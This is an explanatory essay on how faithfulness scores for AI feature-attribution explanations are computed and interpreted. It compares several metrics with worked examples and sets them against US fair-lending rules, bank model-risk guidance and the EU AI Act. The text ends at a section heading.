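# Deciding when an AI explanation's faithfulness score is good enough

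## What a faithfulness score measures and why 0.55 means little alone

A feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature an importance value, a number for how much that feature contributed to the output. The features can be columns in a table, words in a text or patches of an image. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a model that predicts that a patient has the flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can use this list to decide whether to rely on the model. Such explanations are local, meaning that each one concerns a single patient, and another patient with the same prediction may have a different list.

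A faithfulness score is meant to show how accurately the importance values in such a list represent the model's behaviour for that input. Someone who approves explanations before a bank or hospital shows them to people will typically get the score from a software library, along with its range and little else. Whether a score of 0.55 on a scale from −1 to 1 is good enough depends on how the metric works, the model, and what people will use the explanation for.

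### Three ways to produce attributions

An explainer is a method that produces feature attributions. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in the same paper, uses only the model's inputs and outputs. It switches off random subsets of the features, records the model's output for each altered input, and gives more weight to altered inputs that are closer to the original. Then it fits a linear model with a limited number of features to the results. The coefficients of this linear model are the attributions. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that a faithful explanation of this form may not exist if the model being explained is highly non-linear even near the input.

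*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced Kernel SHAP. It also fits a weighted linear model to the outputs for altered inputs, but with weights that make the coefficients approximate Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a joint payoff among players. If features are added one at a time, starting from none, a feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature is added, taken over every possible order. The values add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output.

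Feature ablation is the simplest of the three. It replaces one feature's value, leaves the others alone, and takes the change in the output as that feature's attribution. In the software library Captum, the replacement value is zero unless the user supplies another, according to the *Feature Ablation* documentation. Zero is an extreme value for income, so income can look decisive when it is replaced with zero and unimportant when it is replaced with the average. *Captum A Unified And Generic Model Interpretability Library For PyTorch*, the library's technical paper, points out that the results of LIME and the SHAP methods depend on the same choice.

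Two explainers can disagree without either being wrong. For example, a model with four yes/no features might output 0.6 if the first or second feature is present (or both), plus 0.3 if the third is present, plus 0.1 if the fourth is. With all four present, the output is 1.0. Feature ablation gives attributions of 0, 0, 0.3 and 0.1, because removing only the first feature or only the second doesn't change the output. The exact Shapley values, which average over every order in which the features can be added, are 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, because each of the first two features raises the output by 0.6 in the half of orders where it is added before the other. Both lists are correct by their own definitions, but they would give a reader different ideas of what drove the output.

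### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities of an explanation that people often confuse. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. In the paper's example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in this case, because the judge will act on reasons the model never used.

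An explanation can also look absurd and still be informative about the model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out test messages. LIME's explanation of one prediction rested on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. But "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier could use the word to predict the class. A reviewer who marked the explanation down for looking silly would have dismissed evidence that the dataset was faulty.

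Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need one. Nor does an explanation have to be faithful to improve users' decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking explanations and would make better decisions, although every highlight was arbitrary. Correct labels for the data can't be used to judge faithfulness either, because an explanation has to account for the model's wrong outputs as well as its right ones.

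*Unifying VXAI*, a later review by Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), likewise warns that faithfulness and plausibility do not necessarily go together. A person who sees an unexpected explanation cannot tell whether the explainer or the model has failed. Evaluators can get around this by changing the input, running the model again, and comparing the result with what the explanation implies.

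Such tests measure the degree of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation of a complex model is an approximation and therefore loses information, so every explainer would fail a strict standard. They ask the field to define when a method is "sufficiently faithful" for practical use. A score alone doesn't establish how much faithfulness is sufficient.

### The Faithfulness Estimate, step by step

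*Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) introduces a network that produces an explanation as part of each prediction, and uses a test of this kind to compare it with LIME and SHAP. The true influence of a feature is rarely known, so the paper measures the effect of removing the feature instead. Its metric, now commonly called the Faithfulness Estimate, works as follows for one input and one explanation.

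1. Run the model on the input and record the output, for example the probability it gives to the predicted class.
2. Swap the first feature for its replacement value, leave the rest as they were, run the model again, and record how far the output drops.
3. Restore the first feature and repeat the step for each of the others, which gives one drop per feature.
4. Compute the correlation between the drops and the attributions.

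The online catalogue of evaluation metrics from DFKI, a German research centre for artificial intelligence, lists this metric among those that use the Pearson correlation. With attributions *a* and drops *d*, and a bar for the average of each list, the score is

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(dᵢ − d̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(dᵢ − d̄)²]

It equals 1 when the drops rise in a perfect straight line with the attributions, 0 when there is no straight-line relation, and −1 when they fall in a perfect straight line.

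Step 2 is itself feature ablation. If the explainer is also feature ablation with the same replacement value, its attributions equal the drops, and the score is 1 for any model (unless all the drops are equal, in which case the correlation is undefined). That score follows from the arithmetic and doesn't show that the explainer is good. The exact Shapley values of the four-feature model above score 0 on the same test. Their mean is 0.25, the mean of the drops is 0.1, and the products of the deviations from these means (−0.005, −0.005, 0.010 and 0) sum to 0.

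Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola observe that removing a feature is not always meaningful. With an image model, for example, testers have to paint pixels black or give them an average value to simulate their absence. In their own network, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola could set a feature's coefficient to zero, which they considered more reliable, but someone testing an ordinary model can't do that.

### One score, two very different explanations

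An explanation of eight features, with attributions from 0.08 down to 0.01, might apply to either of two models.

| Feature | Attribution | Drop in model A | Drop in model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

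Every column contains the same eight numbers, so each has a mean of 0.045 and a sum of squared deviations of 0.0042. The products of the deviations add up to 0.0023 for each model, so both scores are 0.0023 / 0.0042, or 0.55.

The three most important features in model A are 3, 4 and 5, but the explanation ranks 1, 2 and 3 highest, so it gets only one of the three right. For model B, the explanation's top three features are correct and in the right order. If a lender used the explanation to tell rejected applicants the three main reasons for the decision, it would mislead them about model A but give them the correct reasons for model B.

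An auditor might have the opposite preference if she wants to confirm that the features at the bottom of the list hardly affect the decision. For model A, the bottom three features (6, 7 and 8) have the three smallest drops. For model B, only one of the bottom three is among the three smallest drops, and feature 8, which the explanation ranks last, has the fourth-largest drop. The score cannot distinguish the two cases because a correlation combines agreement over the whole list, so one large error can lower it as much as several smaller ones elsewhere.

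Squaring a score of 0.55 gives 0.30, which is the share of the variation in the drops that a straight line through the attributions accounts for. The score doesn't mean "55 per cent correct", and it is hard to find anything in the example of which 55 per cent is correct. The explanation gets one of the top three features right for model A and all three for model B. It puts one of the eight features in its exact place for model A and four for model B. For each model, it puts 19 of the 28 possible pairs of features in the right order, which is 68 per cent.

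The sizes of the attributions can also be wrong without affecting the score. If all eight are multiplied by ten, feature 1 gets an attribution of 0.8 even though removing it lowers the model's output by 0.05 or 0.08, and the correlation is still 0.55. An explainer's score is also usually an average over many inputs, and an average of 0.55 may not be close to the score for any of them. For example, one explanation at 1.0 and another at 0.1 have the same average as two at 0.55.

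### The range on paper and the range a model allows

The bounds of −1 and 1 come from the definition of a correlation. They hold for any two lists of numbers, so they carry no information about the model being tested. The *Metrics* page of BEExAI, a library for evaluating explanations, is a typical example. It gives a range of −1 to 1 and an ideal value of 1 for a related metric, faithfulness correlation, but no threshold for an acceptable explanation.

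Faithfulness correlation removes features in groups and compares each drop in the model's output with the sum of the group's attributions. In the four-feature model, removing the first and second features together lowers the output by 0.6, removing the third and fourth lowers it by 0.4, removing either of the first two with the third lowers it by 0.3, and removing either of the first two with the fourth lowers it by 0.1. No set of four attributions can reach a correlation above 0.58 with these six drops, because sums of fixed numbers cannot reproduce a drop of 0.6 for the first two features together and no drop for either alone. On this model and this metric, 0.55 would be close to the best that any feature attribution could do.

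The exact Shapley values reach that maximum of 0.58, up from 0 when features were removed one at a time. The feature ablation values fall from a perfect 1 to exactly 0. The model and both explanations are the same as before, and both metrics run from −1 to 1.

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, make the same point about another common metric, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which is the average fall in a model's output as features are removed one by one in order of importance. They calculated the lowest and highest possible scores for several small models with the same four-feature input. A linear model that spreads its weight over all four features allows scores from 0.5 to 0.75. A model that combines the features in either/or pairs allows 0.325 to 0.6, and one that requires both members of a pair allows 0.65 to 0.925. A score of 0.55 is therefore near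 the bottom of the range for the first model, near the top for the second, and below the lowest possible score for the third.

A perfect explanation doesn't guarantee a particular score either. The weights of a linear model show the correct attributions, and Edin and colleagues used them to get the correct attributions for two such models. These scored 0.75 on the model that spreads its weight across features and 0.90 on the one that relies mainly on a single feature. A fixed pass mark of 0.8 would reject the first explanation and accept the second, although both are correct.

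These are toy models, but the variation is just as large in practice. On one dataset, Edin and colleagues found that the highest attainable AOPC averaged about 0.3 for one language model and about 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the first and poor for the second. They also found eleven studies from leading machine-learning venues that compared AOPC scores across models as if the models shared a scale.

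### Other scores with the same name

Researchers use the word "faithfulness" for more than one quantity. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) surveyed the formulas researchers use for properties of explanations and found papers using the same term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity. Dembinsky and colleagues collected 362 publications on the automatic evaluation of explanations, sorted their metrics into 41 groups, and found no agreed protocol for choosing among them. A score from one paper is therefore hard to compare with a score from another without knowing how each was measured.

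*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a system that explains a model's decisions in ordinary prose. A language model picks explanation tools, drafts an explanation, and tests the draft's claims against the explained model before the user sees them. To score the final explanation, an evaluating language model derives five predictions from it, each of the form "if this part of the situation were different, the model would take that action". The researchers then run the explained model on the altered situations, and the score is the share of predictions that come true.

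On models that play a survival game called Crafter, the system scored 0.46 and its strongest competitor 0.20. Kim and colleagues caution that 0.46 is suited to comparing methods under the same evaluator and is not the fraction of true statements in an explanation. The system's score fell to 0.28 with a smaller language model as evaluator, and it was 0.40 when they scored the same explanations again in a separate run. The system stayed ahead of its competitors each time, so its ranking was much more stable than its score.

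They also tested on three tabular datasets, where the evaluator had only to predict whether a change would raise or lower a probability. A random explanation should score about 0.5 on that task, so the 0.46 that was a clear success in the game would have been worse than chance here. One baseline, a dashboard of raw explanation outputs, scored 0.55 on the diabetes data, barely better than chance. A language model with no access to the explained model averaged 0.74, ahead of the 0.70 for the system that checked its claims. Kim and colleagues suspect that the language model had learned enough about these familiar datasets to predict what a classifier would do.

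A borrowed pass mark most likely comes from testing retrieval-based chatbots, which fetch documents and have a language model write an answer from them. In that setting, faithfulness usually means the share of statements in an answer that the fetched documents support. If an answer makes ten statements and the documents support nine, its faithfulness is 0.9. This score can be read as a percentage, so a pass mark of 0.9 means that no more than one statement in ten may lack support. But the test only compares one text with another, without changing input features to see how the model responds. Its pass mark therefore doesn't apply to a correlation between attributions and drops. A correlation of 0.9 can't be read as a percentage in this way, and on some models and metrics no explanation could reach it.

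## Whether any law or technical standard sets a pass mark

No law or technical standard sets a faithfulness pass mark for US lenders, so the validator, the person who checks a model before a company relies on it, has to choose one. Federal rules require lenders to give rejected applicants accurate reasons, and federal guidance describes how large banks should check their models, but neither specifies a faithfulness metric or a minimum score. The European Union's AI Act and the best-known US government document on explainable AI also describe what an explanation should achieve without setting a minimum score.

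### What US lenders owe a rejected applicant

The most detailed duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US law against discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, which implements it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the regulation and publishes an official interpretation of it. A lender that refuses credit, closes an account or worsens its terms must send the customer a letter, called an adverse action notice, that gives the specific reasons or explains how to get them. The lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score.

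The official interpretation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". This comes close to the definition of faithfulness. When a lender uses a credit scoring system, it may list only factors that the system scored, and it may not leave out a principal one. It must also disclose the real reason even if the applicant might not see how it relates to creditworthiness. The CFPB's example is the age of the applicant's car.

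Other parts of the interpretation deal with decisions made in stages. If a bankruptcy triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must name the bankruptcy. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from the loan officer's review. In that case, an explainer applied to the scoring model would give the wrong reasons, however high its faithfulness score, because the model didn't cause the refusal.

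When a lender uses a credit score bought from outside, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to disclose the key factors that lowered the score, usually up to four. The CFPB doesn't accept these factors as the reasons for refusing the loan.

All of these duties can be checked, but only as a yes or no for each reason in the notice. The notice doesn't have to state how much a factor mattered, or even in which direction. For example, "length of residence" is acceptable when the applicant's residence was too short. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons, though it considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. A correlation over the whole list of attributions therefore depends on a lot of information that the applicant never sees.

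### Two accepted methods, two different notices

The CFPB lets lenders choose how they select reasons from a credit scoring system, and describes two acceptable methods. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average and select the factors where the applicant falls furthest below it. One method uses the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the minimum passing score, and the other uses the average for all applicants.

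The choice of average can change every reason in the notice. Suppose a lender adds up points for five factors and requires at least 170. An applicant with 130 points is 40 short.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average near the minimum | Gap, first method | Average of all applicants | Gap, second method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 50 | 60 | 10 | 85 | 35 |
| Income | 30 | 32 | 2 | 50 | 20 |
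| Length of residence | 10 | 25 | 15 | 22 | 12 |
| Existing debt | 25 | 37 | 12 | 38 | 13 |
| Age of car | 15 | 20 | 5 | 18 | 3 |
| Total | 130 | 174 | 44 | 213 | 83 |

If the lender gives two reasons, the first method produces length of residence and existing debt, and the second produces payment history and income. The two notices share no reasons, even though the CFPB accepts both methods.

The two methods would get very different scores on the Faithfulness Estimate. A validator could take the 40-point shortfall as the output to be explained and replace each factor's points with the average for all applicants. Each replacement would reduce the shortfall by exactly the gap that the second method calculates for that factor, so the second method would score 1 and the first would score 0.04. If the validator used the averages near the minimum instead, the first method would score 1 and the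 second 0.04. A pass mark of 0.5, or even 0.1, would therefore reject one of the accepted methods, and the validator's choice of replacement values would determine which one.

The CFPB also accepts any other method that produces "substantially similar" results to either method, but it doesn't specify how to measure similarity. For a points system like this one, a validator could run both methods and check whether the explainer selects the same reasons as one of them. A machine-learning model that combines factors in more complicated ways has no separate points for each factor, so the lender needs an explainer to produce them and has to decide which applicants to compare against before running it.

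### Guidance withdrawn in 2025 and a rule changed in 2026

For a few years the CFPB also had guidance on machine-learning models. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) told lenders that they could not use a complex algorithm if it left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. A note in the circular covered explainers applied to a finished model, which would include LIME and Kernel SHAP. Because these only approximate the model, lenders "must still be able to validate the accuracy of those approximations", which the note said may be impossible for less interpretable models. The note did not specify a validation method or a required level of accuracy. Circular 2023-03 told lenders not to rely on the checklist in the CFPB's sample forms when the reasons listed there did not accurately reflect their principal reasons.

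Both circulars are on the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* list, among the 67 guidance documents the agency withdrew on 12 May 2025. In its notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the agency explained that its policy was no longer to issue guidance, and it did not dispute what the documents contained. Validators lost an unusually direct federal statement that lenders have to test their explainers. But Regulation B and its interpretation, which the withdrawal didn't change, require accurate reasons, and a lender that has never tested its explainer would struggle to show that its reasons are accurate.

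In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B itself. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page, the final rule did three things:

- It removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could count as discrimination because of its effects alone.
- It narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying.
- It restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups.

The changes leave the duty to send adverse action notices in place, and the page still lists it as part of the regulation. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. Legal 500's *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Amendments* (2026) reports that two organisations sued in October to overturn the rule. Their complaint is about the same three changes, so the case is unlikely to affect the notices.

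A further rule, issued on 1 May 2026, removed the reasons for denial from the data that lenders must collect on small-business loans. This changes record-keeping for the government, but applicants' right to reasons comes from a different part of Regulation B.

### Model-risk guidance for banks

Banks also have guidance on the risk that a faulty or misused model leads to bad decisions. The Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators issued the current version, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, on 17 April 2026. It replaces 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7. The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers ordinary machine-learning models, such as those that score loan applications, but excludes generative and agentic AI.

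The regulators mention explanations once, in the part on whether a model's design is sound. They suggest that for some models, "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models may be more practical than assessing the underlying theory. They don't define these measures or recommend one. The guidance also refers to performance thresholds, but these are the bank's own ("the banking organization's established performance thresholds") and concern how well a model's outputs match real-world outcomes. Meeting such a threshold isn't evidence that a model's explanations are faithful, because a credit model can predict defaults well and still have misleading explanations.

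The regulators state that the model-risk guidance contains no "enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements" and that they will not criticise a bank just for departing from it. They can still act against violations of the law or unsafe practices, so a bank that sends inaccurate adverse action notices can't defend itself by saying the guidance is optional.

The guidance recommends "effective challenge", which is critical review by experts who are independent of the developers and have enough standing to get a model changed. The effort should grow with the model's complexity and with how much depends on it. The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into estimates. Kernel SHAP seems to fit this definition, since it estimates Shapley values with a weighted regression. On that reading, a bank should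 validate its explainer as a separate model, even if it bought the explainer from a vendor.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the two other regulators, also rescinded older documents, including its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models. A validation policy that still cites that guidance or SR 11-7 as the source of a threshold needs a new justification.

### The European Union and technical documents

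The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its main transparency duties on "high-risk" systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Once those duties apply, Article 13 will require providers to make these systems transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers will also have to report the accuracy of the system's output, not of its explanations, and the metrics used to measure it. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. The organisation that made the decision must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Neither article specifies a faithfulness metric or a minimum score.

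The harmonised standards that European standards bodies write to turn the Act's general duties into technical requirements could still set a numerical pass mark. A company that follows such a standard is legally presumed to meet the duties it covers. Validators working under the Act should therefore check the standards for their type of system as well as the Act's articles.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (NIST IR 8312) in 2021. The principles are voluntary and set no minimum score. One of them, explanation accuracy, is that an explanation should correctly reflect the reason for an output or the process that led to it. NIST distinguishes this from the accuracy of the output, much as researchers distinguish faithfulness from predictive performance. Some contracts may instead refer to ISO/IEC TS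 6254, an international technical specification on explainability. A validator bound by such a contract should check the specification for any required method before choosing one.

### Whether there should be a standard metric

Some researchers want regulators and industry to fill this gap. Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, argue that companies cannot show they comply with rules such as Article 13 while every evaluator uses different metrics. They also worry that a company can adjust a metric's settings until its explainer does well, or tune the explainer to score highly without representing the model any better. They propose a core set of metrics that are hard to manipulate, along with benchmarks for fields such as healthcare and finance.

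Seth and Sankarapu work for a vendor, and the paper lists an explainer that Sankarapu helped to develop among the few that can handle several types of data at once. Vendors stand to gain from a standard that their products meet. Still, the concern about manipulation is well founded. In the lending example, a company could raise its score from 0.04 to 1 by changing the replacement values, without changing the model or the explanation. Seth and Sankarapu cite several studies in which such settings influenced faithfulness metrics. To prevent this manipulation, a standard would have to specify the settings as well as the metric.

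A weakness of their proposal is that it would base the metrics partly on human judgement, which Jacovi and Goldberg rule out for measuring faithfulness. Under such a standard, a lender could score better by replacing the actual reason, "age of car", with one that sounds more sensible, even though Regulation B forbids this.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue for choosing a metric by context. They prove that any two of three common metrics can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of these metrics, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, apply to explanations that pick out a few important features. Sufficiency measures how much the output falls when only the selected features remain, so a small fall is good. Comprehensiveness measures the fall when those features are removed, so a large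 fall is good.

The four-feature model from the previous section shows how they can conflict. The model gives 0.6 for either or both of the first two features, 0.3 for the third and 0.1 for the fourth. One explanation selects the first and third features, and another selects the first and second.

| Features selected | Fall when only these remain (sufficiency) | Fall when these are removed (comprehensiveness) |
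|---|---|---|
| First and third | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| First and second | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Sufficiency favours the first and third features because together they reproduce the output better. Comprehensiveness favours the first and second because they are the two that can supply the 0.6, so removing them changes the output more. Neither result is a measurement error. A standard that required one of these metrics everywhere would also decide which of these qualities matters for both doctors and loan applicants.

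Shanklin and colleagues want evaluators to justify their choice of metric by what the explanation is for, the rules that govern it and the interests at stake. They try this on a US bank's proposed procedure for selecting the reasons in adverse action notices, and find that the context supports some of the procedure's choices but leaves others open. Where context does not settle on one metric, a lender could choose among the remaining ones after seeing which gives the best score, which is the abuse that worries Seth and Sankarapu.

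The two positions overlap. Seth and Sankarapu also want metrics that adapt to each field, and Shanklin and colleagues don't consider every metric acceptable. A standard for a single use, such as adverse action notices, could satisfy much of what both want by naming a few acceptable metrics and requiring lenders to record their choice, including the replacement values, before they see any scores. Regulation B already does something similar when it describes two methods for selecting reasons and accepts others that give substantially similar results. A single minimum score would be much harder to defend, even for one use, because Edin and colleagues found that the best score an explanation can reach differs from model to model.

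## Choosing a metric that tests what the explanation claims

No law or standard names a metric, so the validator has to choose one. A pass mark means little until she has decided what readers will take the explanation to claim. Suppose a model outputs 1 if feature A or feature B is present, and 0 otherwise. Both are present, and the explanation names only A.

Readers could take this to mean either that A is enough to produce the output or that the output depends on A. The first reading is true because the output stays at 1 when only A remains. This fall of 0 is the best possible sufficiency score on this model. The second reading is false because B keeps the output at 1 after A is removed. That fall is also 0, which is the worst possible comprehensiveness score.

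### Eight metrics in three families

Shanklin and colleagues sort eight metrics into three families by the claim they test:

- Correspondence: the attribution values match the changes in the output.
- Dependence: disturbing the named features moves the output.
- Retained support: the named features are enough to keep the output up, or disturbing the other features makes no difference.

In the formulas below, s(x) is the model's score for the output in question, such as the probability of the predicted class. φ is the list of attributions and R is the set of named features. The "top k" are the k features with the highest attributions.

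| Family | Metric | Formula | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Infidelity | mean, over changes I, of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])² | Lower |
| Correspondence | Faithfulness correlation | correlation, over sets S of n features, between s(x) − s(x without S) and the sum of φ over S | Higher |
| Dependence | Comprehensiveness | s(x) − s(x without R) | Higher |
| Dependence | AOPC | sum of s(x) − s(x without top k) for k = 0 to L, divided by L + 1 | Higher |
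| Dependence | PGI | mean size of s(x) − s(x with noise in top k), as an area over all k | Higher |
| Retained support | Sufficiency | s(x) − s(R only) | Lower |
| Retained support | Insertion AUC | area under s(top k only) as k rises | Higher |
| Retained support | PGU | mean size of s(x) − s(x with noise outside top k), as an area over all k | Lower |

### Correspondence: do the values match?

*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) introduced infidelity, which uses the attributions to predict how much the output will fall when the features are changed. The evaluator subtracts the amounts in a vector I from the features, multiplies each amount by that feature's attribution in φ, and adds up the results. This sum, φ·I, is the predicted fall. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual falls, so 0 is perfect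 and there is no upper limit.

Unlike a correlation, infidelity detects attributions of the wrong size. If a yes/no feature has an attribution of 0.8 but removing it lowers the output by only 0.08, the squared error is 0.52.

Infidelity scores depend on the units of both the attributions and the output. If replacing an income of 40 (in thousands of dollars) with 0 lowers the output by 0.2, feature ablation gives income an attribution of 0.2. Infidelity multiplies this by the change of 40, which gives a predicted fall of 8, so the evaluator first has to divide the attribution by 40 to get 0.005 per thousand dollars. If the model and the explanation use percentages instead of probabilities, every infidelity score is 10,000 times larger, and a pass mark of 0.01 would become 100.

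The evaluator's choice of changes also determines which explanation scores best. Yeh and colleagues prove that for tiny changes to one feature at a time, the gradient, which is how steeply the output rises with each feature, has the lowest infidelity. If she replaces one feature at a time with zero, feature ablation scores best. If she replaces random groups of features, with probabilities taken from the Shapley formula, Shapley values score best. The last two results need the conversion of units described above. Yeh and colleagues see this as a way to unify existing explainers and design new ones. But a validator comparing Kernel SHAP with feature ablation may have determined the result through her settings before she runs the test.

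Faithfulness correlation demands less, because only the relative sizes of the attributions have to be right. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020) define it in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* for groups of a fixed size. With groups of one feature, it is the Faithfulness Estimate from the first section. For larger groups, there are usually too many combinations to try them all, so they sample some at random and caution that the estimate may be inaccurate. The metric gives no score on the A-or-B model. Removing either feature alone has no effect, and there is only one group of two, so there is no variation to correlate in either case.

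### Dependence: do the named features move the output?

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) introduced comprehensiveness and sufficiency in their current form as part of a benchmark for text models. Its explanations are sets of words. To score an explainer that gives every word an attribution, the benchmark keeps only the top k words, where k is the average number that human annotators marked as evidence in that dataset. A lender could set k to the number of reasons in its notices.

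AOPC removes features one by one and averages the falls in the model's output, so it tests how an explanation ranks features, whereas comprehensiveness tests which features it selects. The formula in the table includes the untouched input (k = 0) in the average, but some versions leave it out. For a linear model with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, removing the features in the correct order gives falls from the original output of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. Their average is 0.75, or 0.60 if the zero at the start is included. With a pass mark of 0.7, this perfect ranking would fail only if the zero is included.

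A related metric adds a second pass that removes the least important features first, and measures the area between the two curves. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) proposed it for heatmaps, which mark the important parts of an image. According to the paper, the area depends on the quality of the heatmap, the quality of the model, and how well the perturbation removes information. A good explanation of a weak model could therefore score low.

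*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) computes the prediction gap on important features (PGI) by adding a small amount of random noise to the top k features, rather than removing them, and measuring how much the output changes in either direction. This tests whether the output is sensitive to those features near their current values, not how much they contributed.

The difference shows up in their results for HELOC, a dataset of credit applicants. For a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, SHAP had a PGI of 0.045, barely above the 0.039 for random attributions and below the 0.076 for gradients. This doesn't show that the SHAP values were wrong. Suppose a model's risk score is 2 × debt + 1 × late payments, with both measured from the average applicant. An applicant has average debt (0) and is 3 above average on late payments. The Shapley values are 0 for debt and 3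 for late payments, which correctly show what sets this applicant apart. But adding 0.1 to debt moves the score by 0.2, while adding 0.1 to late payments moves it by only 0.1, so an explanation that names debt gets a higher PGI. The other HELOC results fit this reading. Multiplying each gradient by the feature's value, which also measures something like a contribution, gave a PGI of 0.046.

The same metric can test different claims on different kinds of data. On tabular data, PGI adds a little noise to the important features. *In-Context Explainers* (2023) adapts it to text by deleting the top k words, because there is no obvious way to add a little noise to a word. The text version tests whether the output depends on the presence of those words, much like comprehensiveness, so a PGI pass mark set for a tabular model shouldn't be applied to a text model.

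### Retained support: are the named features enough?

A sufficiency score can be negative, meaning the model is more confident when it sees only the features the explanation selected. Insertion AUC, introduced by Petsiuk, Das and Saenko in 2018, extends the test to a whole ranking of features. The test starts from a blurred copy of an image and restores its pixels in order of importance. If the ranking is good, the model's output recovers early and the area under the curve is large.

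The prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) measures how much the output moves when noise is added to every feature outside the top k, and less movement is better. A good PGU is easier to get than a good sufficiency score. For example, suppose a model approves everyone with an income above 30 (again in thousands). For an applicant who earns 60, an explanation that leaves out income would get a perfect PGU, because a little noise doesn't take the income below 30. If the evaluator replaced the income with 0, the output would fall from 1 to 0, which is the worst possible sufficiency score. A good PGU therefore supports the claim that small changes to the features outside the top k don't matter, but not the claim that a reader can ignore those features.

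### Three choices inside every metric

Shanklin and colleagues describe all eight metrics in terms of three choices. The evaluator chooses which altered inputs to run the model on (the comparisons), how to grade the model's response to each one (the assessment), and how to combine the grades into one score (the aggregation).

Comprehensiveness makes a single comparison and uses the fall in the output as the score. AOPC averages this fall over several comparisons. One difference between PGI and AOPC is that PGI ignores the direction of the change. If disturbing a named feature raises the output from 0.6 to 0.8, AOPC counts this as −0.2 and PGI as +0.2. An explanation that names evidence against the output would therefore score badly on AOPC and well on PGI.

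The choice of metric can reverse the ranking of two explanations. Shanklin and colleagues call two metrics rank-non-equivalent if, for at least one model, input and pair of explanations, each metric gives a strictly better score to a different explanation. They prove this for infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness using a model with four features and an output of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use each explanation's top two features.

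| Attributions | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation scores best on each metric, and the one with a perfect infidelity score comes last on the other two. That explanation gives the effect of removing each feature alone. Because this model's features interact, those effects reveal little about how the output changes when two features are removed or only two are kept.

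The proof needs only one such case, so it doesn't show how often metrics disagree in practice. The *ERASER* results suggest that disagreement isn't rare. DeYoung and colleagues compared gradients with attention, the weights that a language model gives to different words as it processes a text. On five of their seven datasets, gradients did better on comprehensiveness and attention did better on sufficiency. These scores are averages over many inputs, and attention's lead on sufficiency was small (0.009 to 0.015), so some of the reversals could be noise. Even so, a team choosing between the two explainers would often have picked a different one depending on which metric it used.

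### Incompletely specified or badly measured?

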